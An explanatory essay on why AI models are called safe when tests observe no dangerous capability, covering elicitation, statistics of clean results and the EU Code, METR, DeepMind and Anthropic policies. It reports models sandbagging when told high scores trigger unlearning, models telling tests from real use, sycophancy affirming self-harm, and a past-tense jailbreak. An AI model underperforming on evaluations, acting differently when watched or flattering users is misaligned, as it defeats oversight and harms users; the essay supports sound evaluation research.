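# Calling AI Systems Safe Because No Dangerous Capability Has Been Observed

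## What it means to call an AI system safe because nothing dangerous was seen

Before releasing a model, AI developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's computers. When the tests find none, developers and regulators commonly treat the model as safe, or at least as needing no special safeguards. Much of current practice relies on this reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and such plans typically tie stronger safeguards to test results.

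Testers see a model only under the conditions they set up. A model that fails a test may succeed with better instructions, other tools or more attempts, and the people who deploy it may combine abilities that were tested separately.

A capability is something a model can do when it is properly prompted, equipped and given enough attempts, whether or not anyone has seen it done. An affordance is a resource the model can act with, such as tools, internet access, computing time or other models. A cook whose gas is cut off can't make a hot dinner but still has the skill to do so. According to *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, therefore recommends an audit whenever someone proposes changing a system's affordances. The EU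 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also has them consider both affordances and capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Similarly, a piano teacher who wants to know how well a new pupil plays might let the pupil warm up and choose a familiar piece.

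A capability threshold is a level of a named capability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Similarly, many countries require a number plate and insurance for an electric bicycle whose motor keeps helping above a set speed. A safety category is a class of systems that a rule treats alike, just as a pharmacy sells any over-the-counter medicine without a prescription.

### From a clean result to a safe category

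Testers list dangerous capabilities and run evaluations for them. If no dangerous capability or behaviour appears, the developer concludes that the model lacks those capabilities and so lies below the thresholds. The system then goes into the safety category that requires no further safeguards. Under the EU Code, a developer may also argue that a new model is safe because it resembles an earlier one that counts as safe.

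Two of these steps require assumptions that the test results don't establish. Going from "did not appear" to "the model lacks it" requires assuming that the tests would have brought out the capability if it were there. Going from "lacks these capabilities" to "safe" requires assuming that the list of capabilities was complete and that people will use the same system the testers examined, with the same tools and permissions.

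Safety researchers call a careful version of the first step an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines its aim as proving that a model could not perform some dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. The evidence can be direct, as when the model fails to manipulate human participants in a test, or indirect, as when testers show that the model lacks a skill, such as strategic planning, that they assume the attack requires.

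Company policies often build this inference into their wording. A typical policy commits a developer to adding security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if it finds that a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The commitment requires nothing until then. But developers do not always wait for a positive finding. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

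### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

A single break-in to a test server shows that a model is capable of it, but a hundred failed attempts may be due either to the model or to the way the testers set it to work. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that at first appeared incapable of playing the video game Minecraft. It played effectively once the Voyager project put it inside scaffolding, which is software that surrounds a model and organises its work. Voyager used only ordinary text queries to GPT-4, so the model had the capability throughout the earlier failures.

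About 100 people speak Kalamang, and the language very probably had not appeared in any large model's training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini, Google's model, a grammar book and a dictionary in its input, and it then translated Kalamang sentences into English. A tester who had asked for a translation without the books could have accurately recorded that Gemini failed.

The asymmetry between successes and failures has exceptions. Some successes are spurious, because models can reach correct answers in multiple-choice tests through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Failures to show a dangerous behaviour are also some evidence of safety, and their strength depends on how often a dangerous model would show that behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a clean record is almost no evidence about a very rare behaviour, while a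 single observed harm is equally strong evidence regardless of the number of trials. For common behaviours, a clean record can be stronger evidence than an observed harm.

### Four reasons why nobody saw it

Testers can miss a dangerous capability because they ran too few trials, elicited it weakly, didn't test the combination that produces it, or hadn't listed it as something to test for. The table of results looks the same in all four cases.

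Testers may miss a dangerous output because they make too few attempts. Suppose a model produces a certain harmful output once in 10,000 attempts. A team that makes 500 attempts will miss it about 95% of the time, yet a service that answers millions of requests a day would produce it daily. The remedy is to make more attempts and calculate what a given number of them can rule out, but more attempts cost money. CeSIA mentions over 100,000 calls to a model for a proper assessment on a single benchmark (a standardised test). When the American and British AI safety institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

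Weak elicitation is a different failure, and running more trials with the same poor prompt will mostly not fix it. According to CeSIA, performance can vary by up to 76 percent with the format of the examples in a prompt, and relabelling answer options from (A) to (1) can shift accuracy by around 5 percentage points. Models can also score below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed on arithmetic when their input included a warning that high scores would trigger unlearning, a kind of training that removes a skill. The experiment was contrived, since the researchers supplied the warning, but it undercuts the assumption that a model is performing as well as it can, on which dangerous capability evaluations depend. Testers have to work on the prompts, tools and training they use to elicit performance.

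Even perfect elicitation of single skills can miss a capability combination, in which one system has two or more capabilities at once and can do tasks that need all of them. CeSIA gives the example of one model that plans, a second that has access to information, and a surrounding system with permission to use external tools. None of these parts creates the risk alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how retrieved information supports a plan, memory preserves earlier results, and execution gives a proposed step effects outside the system. To catch such combinations, testers have to examine the assembled system with the permissions it will have in use. The same analysis suggests that developers can restrict permissions to stop a combination from having effects that nobody tested.

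An unknown unknown is a capability or risk that nobody has listed, so no test was designed for it. For example, a driving examiner in 1970 would not have checked whether a candidate texts at the wheel. Running more trials or using better prompts on the existing tests will not help. Evaluators have to explore without a fixed list, and somebody has to monitor the system after release.

The problems have different remedies, so work on one does little to solve the others. A developer who responds to doubts about a clean result by repeating the same tests ten times has addressed only the number of trials.

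### The part that no list contains

Sienicki and Sienicki express what remains as a difference between two sets. In simplified notation:

U = R ∖ A

R is the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter in the settings under assessment. A is the set of those that evaluators have adequately characterised. U is everything in R that is not in A.

The formula cannot be used to list everything in U, because that would require a complete list of R, which nobody has. R can also change when the model does not. Once a company connects a model to its payment system, behaviours that did not matter before become relevant. And whether a capability belongs in A depends on what one accepts as adequate testing, so two careful evaluators could disagree about what to include.

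This matters for coverage, the share of the relevant capabilities, combinations and conditions that a set of tests examines. A developer can report that a model showed nothing dangerous in all 40 tests, but not what fraction of R those tests represent, because the size of R is unknown. It can still list the parts of U it knows about, such as the tools it never connected during testing.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. For a given model, the remainder, U, may contain nothing harmful.

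### Where expert opinion stands in 2026

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus among leading experts and across jurisdictions that AI evaluations fall short, even where governments regulate AI quite differently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It gives three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure. Second, good scores do not reliably carry over into use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more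 reliable models. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a model can fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around safety training.

Tests before release often overstate how useful a model will be in practice, because real tasks are messier than test items. The evaluation gap alone is therefore no evidence that models are more dangerous than they look. But according to the same report, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. This is more worrying for tests that find nothing dangerous, because dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

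In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They concluded that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. They reason that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. They cite OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly missed the model's excessive sycophancy (a habit of agreeing with the user), so it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Evaluators can reduce this bias by testing versions that haven't been trained to refuse, giving models tools, or making small changes to their internal workings, but the participants do not think these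 methods eliminate it.

A document that sets research priorities will naturally focus on unsolved problems, and a consensus is a judgement rather than a measurement. But the contributors to this one included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the criticism comes partly from people at companies that run these tests.

### Finite observation in other fields

A fair objection is that every safety judgement in engineering and medicine also rests on finite observation. A drug trial with 3,000 patients will very probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, but regulators approve the drug anyway and keep monitoring it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. No medicine, aircraft or AI model could be proven free of danger, so requiring such proof would not help distinguish risky systems from harmless ones. It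 is more useful to ask which inferences from a test that found nothing dangerous are good enough, given what would happen if they were wrong.

Older fields have an advantage in judging safety because they do not rely on tests alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind based this safety case on the claim that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers. The reviewers point out that traditional safety engineers support a claim that a dangerous failure cannot occur with formal analysis, testing, operational experience, design rationale, checks on the development process and independent assessment. Google DeepMind relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests and did not argue that this one type of evidence was adequate for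 so serious a claim.

An engineer who has tested a bridge with ten lorries can calculate how it will respond to an eleventh, because structural theory relates tested loads to untested ones. AI researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Claims that an AI model is safe therefore have to rely on clean test results for assurance that, with a bridge, comes largely from calculation.

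## How past observations are written into safety categories

Regulators and developers turn results in which no dangerous capability was observed into safety categories by comparing a new model with something already examined. This may be an older model, the best models available on a certain date, or a list of the abilities an attack would need. Each rule is a procedure for classifying a model, so anyone can apply it to a hypothetical model and check whether an unobserved danger would change the classification.

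### The record of the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. This category depends on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. A regulator applying the definition compares a new model's capabilities with those recorded in the leading models.

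The record of what leading models can do contains only what somebody has measured. Suppose a mid-sized model has a dangerous ability that no leading model has shown. A lawyer could argue that the model exceeds the record because the record has no entry for that ability, or that it doesn't because there is no entry to match or exceed. Neither argument can be made until someone notices the ability.

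The standard of comparison also changes as the leading models improve. An older model may stop matching them although it can still do everything it could before. It does not become harmless when better models come out, though defenders have at least had time to study it.

The Act also presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), even if testing has revealed no dangerous capability. This threshold is crude. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the EU Code of Practice, opens with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would fall under its duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to update the threshold,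 explore criteria based on capabilities, and let providers contest the presumption quickly. The last two changes would make the category more accurate if testers measure capabilities well, but they would also make it depend more on what testers have observed.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code of Practice dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider (a company that puts a model on the market) complies with the Act.

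Before releasing a model, the provider carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

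Appendix 2 provides a shorter route for models that resemble an earlier one. The provider first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, a model can have this status if it meets three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
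2. The provider has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), affordances and safety measures. The Code assumes such visibility for a provider's own models, and for any model on which the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the systemic risks from the model are unacceptable.

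The provider may then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk on three further conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could bring about the harm.
2. On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
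3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The clause on older models comes closest to the bare inference from "not observed" to "safe". A model that was on sale before publication needs no full assessment if the provider knows it well and nobody has reasonable grounds for alarm, so it can qualify largely because no bad news has appeared. The named examples of the most advanced models of that time are OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clause matters less each year for new flagship models, which will fail the second condition because they will outscore those three on general benchmarks, but it remains useful for smaller and cheaper models.

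When comparing a new model with the reference model, the provider must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This fits awkwardly with the rule that the new model may score the same as the reference. The natural reading is that when scores are noisy, the new model should score clearly below the reference, but Appendix 2 gives no number for the margin. The margin also does not apply to the first condition, on new ways of causing harm, which depends wholly on what the provider can imagine.

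The list of known differences omits affordances, such as tools. If a new model has the same skills as its reference but more tools, the provider has to address the tools under the first condition or under "other reasonable grounds". The Code's glossary helps a little by counting a model with different tools as a different version, and "model" in these comparisons means a single version. A favourable comparison of a version without internet access therefore does not automatically cover the version that has it.

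### What the status saves a provider

A similarly safe model doesn't need independent external evaluators before release. After release, its provider doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model for further study. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model is similarly safe with respect to every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. If all of the provider's models are similarly safe, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety framework.

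Most of these exemptions reduce the number of outsiders who examine the model. The provider itself decides that the model qualifies, and in doing so excludes the people most likely to find what it missed. The provider must still send the AI Office a Model Report justifying how the model meets the criteria for both statuses. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example because it gave the model new tools or a serious incident occurred.

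A reference model can lose its status, for instance when new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or bring the newer model under all the Code's duties, including every part of the assessment the provider had skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the provider to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, but other parts of the Code would if the provider found that the newer model's own risks were unacceptable and could not reduce them.

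The text seems to prevent a chain in which each model serves as the reference for the next and every link adds a "minor increase". A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the six-month rule describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On that reading, a model classed as similarly safe cannot be the reference for another.

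### Two reference models and one new model

The Code grants both statuses "with regard to a systemic risk", one risk at a time. The invented case below tests whether a provider could use this risk-by-risk approach to combine two safe models into a dangerous one. It is an analysis of the text and does not report any ruling by the AI Office.

A provider has two reference models. R1 is good at hacking but does poorly on long tasks. R2 can work alone for days but has little hacking skill. The new model, N, is as good at hacking as R1 and can work alone for as long as R2.

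| Model | General ability | Cyber skills | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| R2 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| N | 70 | 80 | 80 |

For cyber offence, the provider compares N with R1, and both score 70 on general ability and 80 on cyber skills. For loss of control, it compares N with R2, and both score 70 on general ability and 80 on autonomy. Appendix 2 does not require the same reference model for every risk, so with a narrow choice of benchmarks, N passes the score test for both risks.

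Yet N may be much more dangerous than R1 or R2. A cyberattack that a model runs by itself needs both cyber skills and autonomy, so a crude estimate of its danger is the product of the two. That is 80 × 30 = 2,400 for R1 and for R2, and 80 × 80 = 6,400 for N, more than two and a half times as much.

The biggest obstacle is the condition on known differences. The provider knows that N scores 80 on autonomy and R1 only 30, and it would be hard to argue credibly that this difference could not foreseeably raise the risk of cyberattacks in any material way. The Code's description of cyber offence mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the scaling up of attacks. Autonomy is also among the 14 capabilities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk, and its glossary defines such a source as a factor that might give rise to a risk alone "or in combination with other factors".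 The comparison with R2 has the same problem in reverse, since a model that can break into computers may also be harder to shut down.

The condition on new scenarios should also stop N. A human attacker using R1 had to direct the work at every stage, whereas one person using N could start fifty intrusions and leave them to run unattended. A provider that writes its scenarios carefully would see this as a materially different route to harm.

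Whether the score test itself stops N depends on the benchmarks. If the provider counts autonomy as a capability specific to cyber risk, N fails against R1 by 50 points. A benchmark of long, realistic intrusions would also expose the combination directly, but short hacking puzzles would not.

Finally, besides judging each risk separately, the provider must decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. Appendix 2 does not remove that duty. But the Code leaves the provider to describe how it will judge the overall risk, so a weak method could let N pass.

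A careful provider would therefore find that N does not meet the conditions in Appendix 2. But the most important conditions depend on what the provider knows or reasonably foresees. If autonomy were replaced with an ability that nobody had thought to connect to hacking, N would meet every condition without any dishonesty by the provider.

A stricter comparison would require one reference model that N does not exceed in any measured capability:

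c_i(N) ≤ c_i(R) for every capability i

Here c_i is a model's score on capability i. N would fail against R1 because of its autonomy and against R2 because of its cyber skills, even if nobody had considered the combination. The test still doesn't cover capabilities that nobody measures. Many harmless models would also be ineligible for the short route because they are better than their predecessors at something like Portuguese.

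### A fixed date and a minimal set

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has drafted a template policy called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. A developer that adopts it regards its model as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if the model meets three conditions. It must be less capable in general than the best models of early 2024 (an example date that developers can change). It must score substantially lower than those models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous skills. It must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

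A model must score below the threshold on every benchmark to stay in the safe group, so one high score is enough to remove it. This matters for models with uneven abilities. In the template's reference scores, OpenAI's o1-mini gets 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-4o gets 39.0%. A rule that averaged all the scores could place such a model behind the frontier even if it were excellent at mathematics.

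The developer can check the condition on training data without testing the model, unlike the other two conditions. A model trained on biological sequences might do badly on general knowledge and still be useful for designing a pathogen, so comparing it with chatbots could be misleading.

Unlike the moving threshold in Article 3(64), a fixed date doesn't make a model "safe" because its competitors improved. The public has also used the models of early 2024 for more than two years, though mostly with the tools of the time. Newer scaffolding could bring out more capabilities, as Voyager did with GPT-4. The template tells developers to try several kinds of scaffolding only if they include agent benchmarks (tests in which the model carries out tasks with tools), which are optional.

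METR's template would not detect the combination in N either. If R1 and R2 both stay under every threshold, N does too, unless a benchmark needs both skills at once, because N otherwise scores the same as one or the other on each benchmark. The template's main protection is that it has developers set the thresholds conservatively. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%, and the template calls for thresholds significantly below both the experts and the reference models.

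Once a model breaks any of the three conditions, the developer must provide much stronger evidence. It has to identify tasks a dangerous model would need to be able to do, and show that its own model can't do them even after a serious effort with fine-tuning, tools and several cooperating copies. If it can't rule a capability out, it must add safeguards or halt, which is a form of precautionary classification. METR still accepts that a developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of another model that has already gone through such tests.

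Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. Its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), then defines a Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". If evaluations indicate that a model reaches no such level, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

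The rule's logic is sound if a path to harm really needs every capability in the set, because a model that lacks one of them cannot take that path. The rule can also single out N. Analysts who had thought of a model running its own cyberattacks would put both cyber skills and autonomy in the set. R1 and R2 would each lack one, and N would have both. Neither the Code's score test nor METR's thresholds would distinguish N in this way.

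The word "foreseeable" matters as much here as in the EU's text, because analysts can't define a set of capabilities for a path they didn't think of. A set can also be too large. If a human accomplice or a second model can supply a missing skill, there is a shorter path that needs fewer capabilities, and the analysts have to define a level for that path too.

The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe risks. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that automate AI research or act against their developers' intentions. The company now accepts a model's risk without further mitigation only if the model stays below these thresholds too. On its page about the framework, the company says it wants to address risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025).

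Version 3.1 also narrowed the conditions for assessing a model again. Under version 3.0, set out in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), later versions of a deployed model needed a further risk assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk.

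Google DeepMind decides whether a model has changed enough to need a full assessment by looking at its origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its performance on general benchmarks. Sometimes it also runs light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. An update that combined two existing skills without changing the benchmark results might not trigger a full assessment. The company tries to reduce this risk by testing models with the kinds of scaffolding and extra computing power that outsiders are likely to add. It also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that a warning should come before a model crosses a critical level between assessments.

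### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

All these rules depend on the assumption that evaluators can tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its first policies on the same assumption and has since partly given it up.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The second version, from October 2024, replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious compared with the threshold that matters.

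A clean result was not enough to meet this standard. A model that narrowly failed a test was below the threshold but not far below it, so the company would have had to investigate further. The consequences were also firm, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

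But "far" is vague without a unit. The first version had called for a sixfold buffer between the models under test and the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The second version dropped the number and asked for informal estimates of how further training and research would change the results.

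By early 2026 the problem had shifted from measuring how far a model was below a capability threshold to telling whether it was still below it. In the post introducing version 3, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its example is biology, where its models know enough to pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

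In February 2026 Anthropic also determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. On a page recording changes to its policy, the company wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy did not require one for models below the threshold.

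This failure differs from the case of N, where a clean result was misleading. Here the tests stopped giving clean results before anyone could show that the model was dangerous, so it fit neither of the two categories. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Version 3, in force since February 2026, makes the box less important. Under version 3.4, effective from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered. It describes the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and says whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis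 when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly.

N illustrates the change. It is no better than R1 at hacking and no more autonomous than R2, so someone at Anthropic would have to judge whether combining the two abilities makes it significantly more capable. If not, Anthropic could release N without its own analysis. N would still appear in the next Risk Report, at most about seven months later. A report may leave out the 30 days before its publication, and the next may take six months. Similarity to earlier models would therefore only delay the analysis, although Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

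One threshold in the new policy covers AI systems that combine heavy reliance by people, extensive access to sensitive assets, and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two features depend on how the model is deployed, so they could change overnight without any change to the model, and benchmark scores would not show them.

The change also weakened the link between what Anthropic finds about a model and what it must then do. The thresholds are now listed with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone. Its reasons for the change included ambiguity, slow government action, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company might find impossible to achieve. On the last point, it cites a judgement by RAND, a research organisation,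 that protecting a model against the most capable states is not currently possible.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

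### Why have such categories at all

If every model were fully assessed, there would soon be more work than the people able to do it could handle. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. If 200 models came under the Act and each needed one such evaluation for each of the four specified risks, the evaluations would take 16,000 team-days, or about 70 years for a single team. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, who would have to read the resulting reports in addition to their other work.

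Much of this work would produce no new information. A slightly smaller and cheaper version of a model that experts have already studied probably needs less scrutiny than the first model of a new generation. The Code therefore makes scrutiny proportionate to risk and does not require providers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. METR's template applies the same reasoning to developers behind the frontier, who can start with benchmarks that take few resources and run more intensive tests only once a model does too well on those benchmarks.

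Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods, so it lengthened the interval to six months. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it believed the risk of seriously underestimating the models was low. Even so, ten hurried evaluations of minor updates could easily be less informative than one good evaluation of the model they all derive from.

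Some comparisons with older models are also convincing on their own. The Code exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief who steals the weaker model gains little beyond what they could already download. This argument holds even if the downloadable model is unsafe, as long as it is better at everything the thief might want. A model like N is stronger than each older model in one of two respects, so its provider would have to find a single downloadable model that surpasses it in both.

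## How much evidence a clean test result gives

Safety categories such as those in the EU Code and METR's template rely on tests in which a dangerous capability did not appear. For a single listed capability, the strength of that evidence is simple to calculate. Suppose testers try n times to get a model to do something dangerous and fail every time. Let p be the chance that one attempt under those conditions succeeds. A clean result rules out high values of p but not low ones.

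### The rule of three

If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore

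p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and recommended it for more than 30 patients.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the rule puts the upper limit on its harm rate at 3/520, or about 0.6%. Tests in which a model works through a long task with tools are expensive, so they often include far fewer attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute built a statistical framework that can handle evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. If a model fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the exact equation still allows a success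 rate of up to 14%.

If the success rate were exactly 0.57%, someone who made another 520 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the model would still have the capability.

The rule gives a pessimistic limit, which people sometimes mistake for a best estimate. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, adding several such limits together makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose testers try 300 times to elicit each of two harmful behaviours and never succeed. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each, which adds up to 2%. But if the two rates did add up to 2%, the chance that all 600 attempts would fail would be only about 0.25%. The data support a limit of 1% on the sum.

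Another approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the success rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend priors based on real information, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 520 clean attempts, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the next 520 will also be clean. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives 71%. A prior based on real information about an AI model might take into account that a slightly larger model from the same developer can do the task, or that no model has come close.

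### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator may have two views of a model in mind and want to know how strongly a clean result favours one over the other. Bandana Kaur works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026. On the first view the model's risk is elevated, with harm rate p₁. On the second its risk is acceptable, with a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

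Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

After a clean test result, the regulator multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio, Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero means the result is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that a model has elevated risk, and the model then does no harm on 520 test prompts. If an elevated-risk model does harm on 1% of prompts and a lower-risk model on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.07, and the probability of elevated risk falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Part of the reason is that two models with such similar rates are hard to tell apart with any test. But even if the alternative were a model that never did harm, Λ would be 0.59 and the probability would still be 37%.

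Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, which is a clean result from a model that has the harm rate being tested for. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts bring this chance below 5%. Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed for a 5% chance of false certification | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold, against a model half as harmful |
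|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Testers can afford only a limited number of prompts. If they can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate, rather than half that rate, only if the given rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Cutting the odds a hundredfold raises the minimum to about 9 in 100,000. How large a cut to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur does not assert that the rate of any particular weapons-related harm is below the minimum, because those rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

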